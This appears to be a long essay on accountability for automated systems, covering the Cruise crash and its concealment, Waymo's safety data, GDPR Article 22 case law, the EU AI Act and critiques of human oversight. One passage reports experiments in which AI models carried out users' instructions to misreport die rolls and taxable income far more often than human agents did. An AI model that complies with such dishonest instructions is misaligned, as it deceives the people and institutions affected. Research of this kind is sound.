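| Operating company | Decides where and when the cars run | Can ground the fleet, but not within seconds |
| Software developer | Writes, trains and tests the system | None, having settled the car's response beforehand |
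| Regulator | Grants permits and investigates crashes | None |

Waymo develops its own software and runs its own taxis, as Cruise did, so one company often fills both roles.

Remote staff mostly do not drive the cars. Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that nobody continuously supervised the Cruise car. Contractors in Arizona, about 700 miles away, connected to it after the crash. Waymo says its remote staff respond to requests from its cars but do not drive them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. The company said a surge in requests for confirmation had delayed the replies. Remote staff can therefore get a stalled car moving again, but they are unlikely to prevent a collision that develops in two seconds.

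### Nine seconds in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. An empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were coming towards her side by side. Koopman reconstructed what followed from a technical report that Cruise had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
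| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk and starts to cross the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to steer and brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs her over |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
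| 1.83 | The taxi sets off again with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police cited both the driver and the woman for traffic violations and considered the driver most at fault.

Exponent thought the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that, by Exponent's own calculations, the taxi would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. By a rough calculation, a car braking hard at 18.4 mph needs about 14 feet to stop, which left the taxi about seven feet, or just over a quarter of a second, to react. No human could respond that fast, and the software took about half a second. But the taxi's camera had also recorded the Nissan hitting her, and if the taxi had started braking then, it would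 have had plenty of time.

The dragging is much harder to excuse. At the moment of impact, the taxi's laser sensors detected little more of the woman than a raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this because of a map error. By the time the Arizona contractors connected, the taxi was moving again. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

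### Responsibility for the injury

Exponent found no hardware or software failure that contributed to the crash. This makes Cruise look worse, because the taxi was operating as designed when it moved off.

Matthias's argument about learning machines applies, at most, to a small part of this case. A learned model predicted that the woman would leave the taxi's lane before the taxi reached her, so it sped up while she was in front of it. The prediction was correct, but California law tells drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. People at Cruise, however, had chosen the policy of pulling over after certain collisions. They could have foreseen that a person might end up under a car after a crash and that the sensors might miss her, even though they could not have foreseen a Nissan throwing someone into the taxi's path that evening. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited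 for remote staff to approve any further movement.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise said that a car with the new version would have stayed still in the same situation. The update was ready about five weeks after the crash, so Cruise's engineers were able to fix the problem. We can therefore trace the dragging to Cruise's design decisions, though the public record doesn't show who approved them. The Nissan's driver is still to blame for the first collision and for leaving.

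Cruise paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, Fortune (2024) reported. Because the case was settled, no court had to decide how much of her injury the dragging had caused.

### Responsibility for the concealment

The people who spoke to regulators the next day had not designed the pull-over manoeuvre, and if they had simply described it, they would have had nothing to hide. The main evidence of what they knew is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published (Cruise, 2024). The technology writer Luu has summarised its timeline.

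At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in an online chat that the taxi had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging came up. At 6.45 the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the head of communications discussed a press statement that blamed the Nissan and left out the dragging, and decided not to correct it.

Later that morning, Cruise staff met the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had given Cruise its driverless permit. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that also left out the dragging. A second report, submitted ten days after the crash, left it out too. Nobody had told the paralegal who submitted that report to add it.

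The paralegal had the power to change the second report but apparently lacked the knowledge, while many of the people in the morning meetings had both. They could say that they expected the video to show what had happened, and Cruise did send NHTSA a full copy that day, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging completely. But once the video froze, anyone who knew what it showed could have described the rest in a sentence.

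The lawyers Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had provided a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors and had not interviewed any regulators. But Cruise made its admission in a deal that let it avoid a trial, and a company may sign such a deal without fully agreeing with the facts in it. The admission is still the stronger evidence because it was so much against Cruise's interest.

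Prosecutors brought the criminal charge against the company, not any individual. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, had ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise then paid the maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.

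These penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise reported or failed to report. They were small for a company backed by General Motors, and losing its permit hurt it much more. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October 2023, citing danger to the public and the missing information. Vogt resigned the following month, and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. Losing a job is a real consequence, but Cruise, not an independent forum, decided whom to dismiss.

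### Waymo's record against human drivers

Cruise had driven more than five million miles before it first injured a pedestrian, so a short clean record is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's record is much longer, at 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

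| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any vehicle's airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The comparison comes from Waymo, but other researchers can check it, because American companies must report these crashes to NHTSA and Waymo publishes a list of the ones it counted. The expected numbers are more open to dispute. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, using a national estimate that may not suit each city. The human benchmark also varies, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 everywhere. But even if Phoenix's benchmark applied in all five areas, Waymo would still have about 66% fewer injury crashes.

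The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance paper, summarises a comparison that partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, injury liability claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in the comparison with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

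*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Its results are broadly consistent with earlier studies, which found especially large reductions at intersections, but they can't show how often driverless cars crash.

The figures are weak evidence about deaths, because Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, and at that rate one would expect only about three in the distance Waymo has driven. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results may not hold for other companies' cars.

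Driverless cars with a good average safety record can still have particular faults. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars that could run into gates and chains. In December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, where the school district reported further violations after a software update. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

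When a human driver wrongly passes a school bus, only that driver has made the mistake, but a flaw in shared software can repeat it in thousands of cars. The company can also correct all of those cars at once if it understands the flaw.

### Danaher's retribution gap

In a 2016 article, John Danaher introduced the *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves punishment. He argued that when people suffer harm, others look for a wrongdoer to punish. As robots cause more of the harm, people will keep looking, but a robot can't deserve punishment, and its makers often won't either. Danaher worried that people might then punish a scapegoat or lose respect for the law. He did not claim that the desire to punish is always good, and he noted that opponents of retribution might welcome the change.

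One reply is that compensation and prevention matter more than punishment, and Waymo's figures make this reply persuasive. Suppose, generously to Danaher, that all 1,024 expected injury crashes would have had a blameworthy driver, and that none of Waymo's 183 had anyone to blame. There would be 1,024 fewer people to punish, but in 841 of those cases the reason would be that no injury happened, and it would be strange to regret that.

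The possible moral loss is therefore limited to the remaining 183 crashes. That number overstates the loss because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and some of the 88 front-to-rear collisions between vehicles among them may have been another driver's fault. Human drivers can also go unpunished, as the Nissan's disappearance shows.

But Waymo's lower crash rate is little comfort to the people its cars do injure, since they are not the people it spares. An injured person may want more than money, and on Kiener's view the company would owe her an explanation even if nobody there was at fault. If she got a truthful explanation, compensation, and evidence that the company had fixed the problem, it is hard to see what punishing a blameless engineer would add.

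The day after a Cruise car drove off with a woman underneath it, safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer refused, and the cars stayed on California's roads for another three weeks, although managers knew what had happened to the woman. Prevention depends on companies admitting what happened, so there is a good preventive reason to punish concealment even when the original mistake was innocent.

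### Whether a driverless taxi is under human control

A system can be judged by whether it is under *meaningful human control*, without asking whether someone could have grabbed the wheel. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The Cruise taxi responded to a sensible reason for moving, to get out of traffic, but not to the far stronger reason for staying still. Waymo's record suggests that its cars respond more reliably than an average driver to the reason to avoid hurting people. In Austin, though, they failed to respond properly to a stopped school bus.

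The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Having made an earlier choice that led to the harm is not enough. A passenger doesn't meet the condition, because she knows little about the software. A remote contractor who connects after the car has moved is also a poor candidate. The best candidate is whoever approves how the car behaves after a crash and knows the limits of its sensors. Cruise may have had such a person, but its own lawyers found that the company had fundamentally misunderstood its duty to be accountable, so it looks doubtful that she met the second half of the condition.

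Neither condition requires anyone to watch the road, so a well-designed driverless taxi could be under more meaningful human control than the test car in Tempe. That car's operator could brake at any moment, but its software did not expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The standard's weakness is that a company can easily claim to meet it, while outsiders can't easily tell from crash counts whether the manager who signed the safety documents understood them.

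### Naming the responsible party in advance

A law can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle the government authorises to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine a company that falls short or suspend its authorisation.

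Some authorised cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. The person who may have to take over is the *user-in-charge*. She can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is in control, but she must respond to a proper request to take over, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. This protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone. The protection would not have helped a driver like George McGee in Florida, because Autopilot required him to supervise it throughout. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, only passengers, so a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

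The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This makes concealment a separate offence from dangerous driving, a distinction that was needed in the Cruise case. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the mistake was in the map, the sensors or the software. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

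In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, state law has allowed officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. The company must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. The notice is not a fine, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo. Twenty notices for the same illegal turn would give the department good reason to ask who had approved the software.

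## Whether requiring a human decision keeps a human responsible

Britain's law on self-driving cars names a company that must answer for the driving. For decisions about credit, benefits and jobs, lawmakers have more often required a person to take part. They hope that this person will catch the software's mistakes and that someone will answer for the result. But the official at the invented benefits agency takes part in every decision and has never refused a match.

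### The right not to be judged by software alone

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

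An organisation may leave such a decision to software only if a contract with the person requires it, if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects her interests. In each case she can give her side, contest the result and have a human review the decision.

If the benefits agency let its program stop payments without an official, Article 22 would require a law allowing this, and the parents could insist that a person reconsider. Article 22 does not protect them if the official stays and his click counts as a human decision. European regulators say that the human's part must be meaningful and not a token gesture, but the parents cannot see how he works.

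### When a score is the decision

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, one organisation ran the software and another made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

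If SCHUFA had been right, OQ could not have got a proper explanation from anyone. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA, on its argument, had made no decision to explain. The court closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

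Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling relies on the German court's description of how lenders behave. If a lender actually weighed the score against an applicant's salary and savings, the score might not count as the decision.

The test is useful because it looks at what happens to people with low scores, regardless of who signs the letter. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial rejected about three in five of the software's strongest alarms, so an alarm did not decide the outcome. The benefits official is at the other extreme and accepts every match. But the court ruled on a case involving two separate organisations, and did not say whether a program that advises an agency's own staff can be the decision-maker. The court's concern that organisations would get round Article 22 seems to apply there too.

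The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. It left the German court to decide whether German law properly authorised SCHUFA's scores.

### An explanation the person can use

The right to contest a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

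The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach its result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because she could not be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

Telling people what would have changed a decision helps them find wrong data more than it helps them find a bad rule. For example, suppose a phone company accepts applicants with at least 60 points, and Jana has 52. She got 5 points for having lived at her address for one year, and would have got 15 for five years. The company tells her that with five years at the address she would have scored 62 and passed. If she has actually lived there for six years, she now knows which record to correct. But if the record is right, she knows only why she failed,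 not whether it is fair to count time at an address.

A company can't refuse to explain an automated decision to the person it affects just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the protected material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This is close to pure answerability, since the company must give the explanation whether or not it did anything wrong. But CK was still trying to enforce an Austrian court's October 2019 ruling in her favour more than five years later, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract. The explanation also comes from the company and need not identify anyone who chose the method.

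### Europe's AI Act and Britain's looser rules

The EU's AI Act tries to make human oversight effective from the start. Its oversight rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits and AI that assesses people's credit. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if a human made the final decision.

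These oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The invented agency's address match would therefore probably fall outside the Act, and so would an income-averaging formula like Robodebt's, although both can do a lot of harm.

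Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software even when none of the three exceptions applies. The stricter rules remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. Organisations must still give people information about the decision and a chance to respond, and let them ask for a human to intervene.

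British parents can have a person review their case after an automated decision, but the law no longer generally requires a person to take part beforehand. Parents lose little from this change if the official would only have clicked "confirm", and agencies have less reason to employ someone just to click. Parents lose more if a competent official would have spotted the mistake before their payments stopped.

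The European Commission has proposed something similar. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour and a critic of the plan, the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text from EU governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own position.

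### Green's case against human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that policymakers who require human oversight assume, without having tested it, that people can provide it. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

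Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get round, because on a literal reading any human involvement is enough to avoid them. When people have discretion over whether to follow an automated recommendation, they often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges with risk scores frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted the system too much, judging facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

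The policies that ask for meaningful involvement don't define it precisely, but Green finds three requirements in them. The reviewer must be free to disagree, understand the system, and consider all relevant information instead of depending on the system's advice. He doubts all three because the judges were already free to disagree, explanations can make people trust advice more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

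Some simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer can make things worse. Suppose software gets 900 out of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer reverses half of the 100 mistakes, which sounds impressive, but also reverses one in ten of the correct decisions. She has removed 50 errors and added 90, so there are now 140. (This may still be an improvement if the errors she removed were much more harmful, such as payments wrongly stopped, than the ones she added.)

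Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift blame to junior staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

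He also criticizes the Wisconsin court that let judges consult risk scores when sentencing. The court upheld a sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that if a score is never allowed to change a sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, its quality matters. Rubel and colleagues had defended the court for insisting that judges have independent reasons. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a score might prompt a judge to reread the file and find a reason she can state and defend. But the score has then influenced the sentence, so Green is right that a court should ask how good the score is.

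His alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish its reasons for thinking the algorithm is suitable and evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. This would make senior people defend a decision they might otherwise leave an official to answer for. But approval would have to lapse whenever an agency changed its procedure, as HMRC did when it moved the employment check after its pilot.

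### Reviews that caught mistakes

One could reply to Green that many of the failures he describes come from badly designed review, and his own article includes some evidence for this. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that estimates the risk that the authorities will eventually have to take a child into care. Staff see the score when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a fault had made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

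A second approach is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice. Green cites experiments, including one of his own, in which this improved the results. In one of them, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people were less likely to accept bad advice with such designs than with ordinary explanations. But the participants liked the most effective designs least, so a busy office might well drop them.

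Green answers that checking a prediction is harder than making one, and that agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff. This is persuasive if the reviewer has only the information the software had, but much less so if she has other information too. Staff in HMRC's pilot, for example, could check employment records as well as travel data, and staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account of what was happening to the child.

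A stronger objection from Green is that even a perfect reviewer can't correct a system whose purpose is wrong. A careful tax examiner can check whether a claim for a child is valid, but she can't decide that the agency should have audited business income instead. Good review of individual cases may even make the agency's choice of target harder to criticise.

Green and his critics are closer than they first appear. Green would let agencies rely on human review once they prove that it works, and his critics need the same proof.

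### Telling a machine to maximise profit

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the person who instructs the machine at the start of the process, rather than the reviewer at the end.

Researchers gave American participants a standard test of honesty. Each person saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. The researchers ran the experiment first with 597 people and then with 801 who could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar.

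| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with a written rule, a participant had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", but with the dial she could get the same money without stating a false number. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid admitting to themselves what they are asking for.

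The exact figures need some caution because some of the apparent cheats may just have been careless. The dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The sums were also tiny. Still, carelessness can't easily explain why so many people who wrote out a rule for every roll were dishonest, when almost nobody who reported in person was. The researchers had not expected that difference.

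The tax version used written instructions instead of a dial. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to report their income and pay 35% tax on the amount they declared. The tax went to the Red Cross. Each participant declared income themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI model. On average, they wanted the human to declare slightly more of their income than the AI (85.0% versus 82.9%). A version of the die-roll task with written instructions showed no clear difference. Being able to give vague instructions seems to increase cheating more than having a machine as the agent.

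When told to be completely dishonest, human agents complied in only about 25% to 40% of cases, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models complied in about 60% of cases in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

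A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" didn't know which rolls the machine would misreport. This resembles the unpredictability that worried Matthias, but it is a poor excuse. She could foresee the kind of thing the machine would do, so the lie can be traced to her choice of setting. When the researchers showed the three sets of training examples to a separate group, most people correctly predicted how a machine trained on each would behave.

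The same reasoning applies to a manager who tells a program to cut spending and deliberately doesn't ask how, although an experiment with a few cents at stake can't show how common such managers are. A law that covers only the human at the end of the process won't apply to this manager. Letting a program replace her staff may also remove a safeguard, because some of them would have refused her orders.

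### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach her own view. An official who confirms 200 matches in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has at most two and a quarter minutes for each. If finding out where a child lives takes five minutes and a telephone call, 200 matches would take him nearly 17 hours. To allow that much time, the agency would have to employ more than twice as many officials or check fewer families. Whoever refuses to do either has decided that most matches will go unchecked, and should be held accountable for that decision.

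The person making the decision also needs information that the software didn't use, or at least the evidence behind its result. An official who is told only that there is a "mismatch" has no grounds to disagree, but he could check the result if he were also given the name of the child's school. It helps if he can form an opinion before he sees the software's result, and he should know how often the software is wrong and in which kinds of case.

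*Authority to overrule* must include the power to choose a different result, such as continuing the payment while the reviewer makes enquiries. A reviewer who can only delay a decision that someone else will make anyway does not meet the control condition. The reviewer should also be able to report recurring faults to someone who can change the program, since otherwise he will keep correcting the same mistake.

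Finally, reviewers must face *no penalty* for using that authority honestly. A manager can take it away without changing any rule, by marking staff down for working slowly or disagreeing too often. The AI Act requires competence, training, authority and support, but it does not expressly protect reviewers from their employer's targets. Asking for written reasons is reasonable, provided that confirming a harmful decision takes as much explanation as refusing it, because tired reviewers will confirm decisions if only refusals need explaining.

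An agency could check whether human review is working by slipping in cases that it knows to be wrong, as airports do when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose the benefits agency plants ten false matches, stops the program from acting on them, and finds that the official has confirmed all ten. His managers then know that the review does not protect anyone, and they can no longer blame him when another false match stops a family's payment. Counting refusals is a less reliable check. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the software is really deciding, but a reviewer should seldom disagree with a system that is seldom wrong, and a quota of refusals would encourage her to reverse correct decisions.
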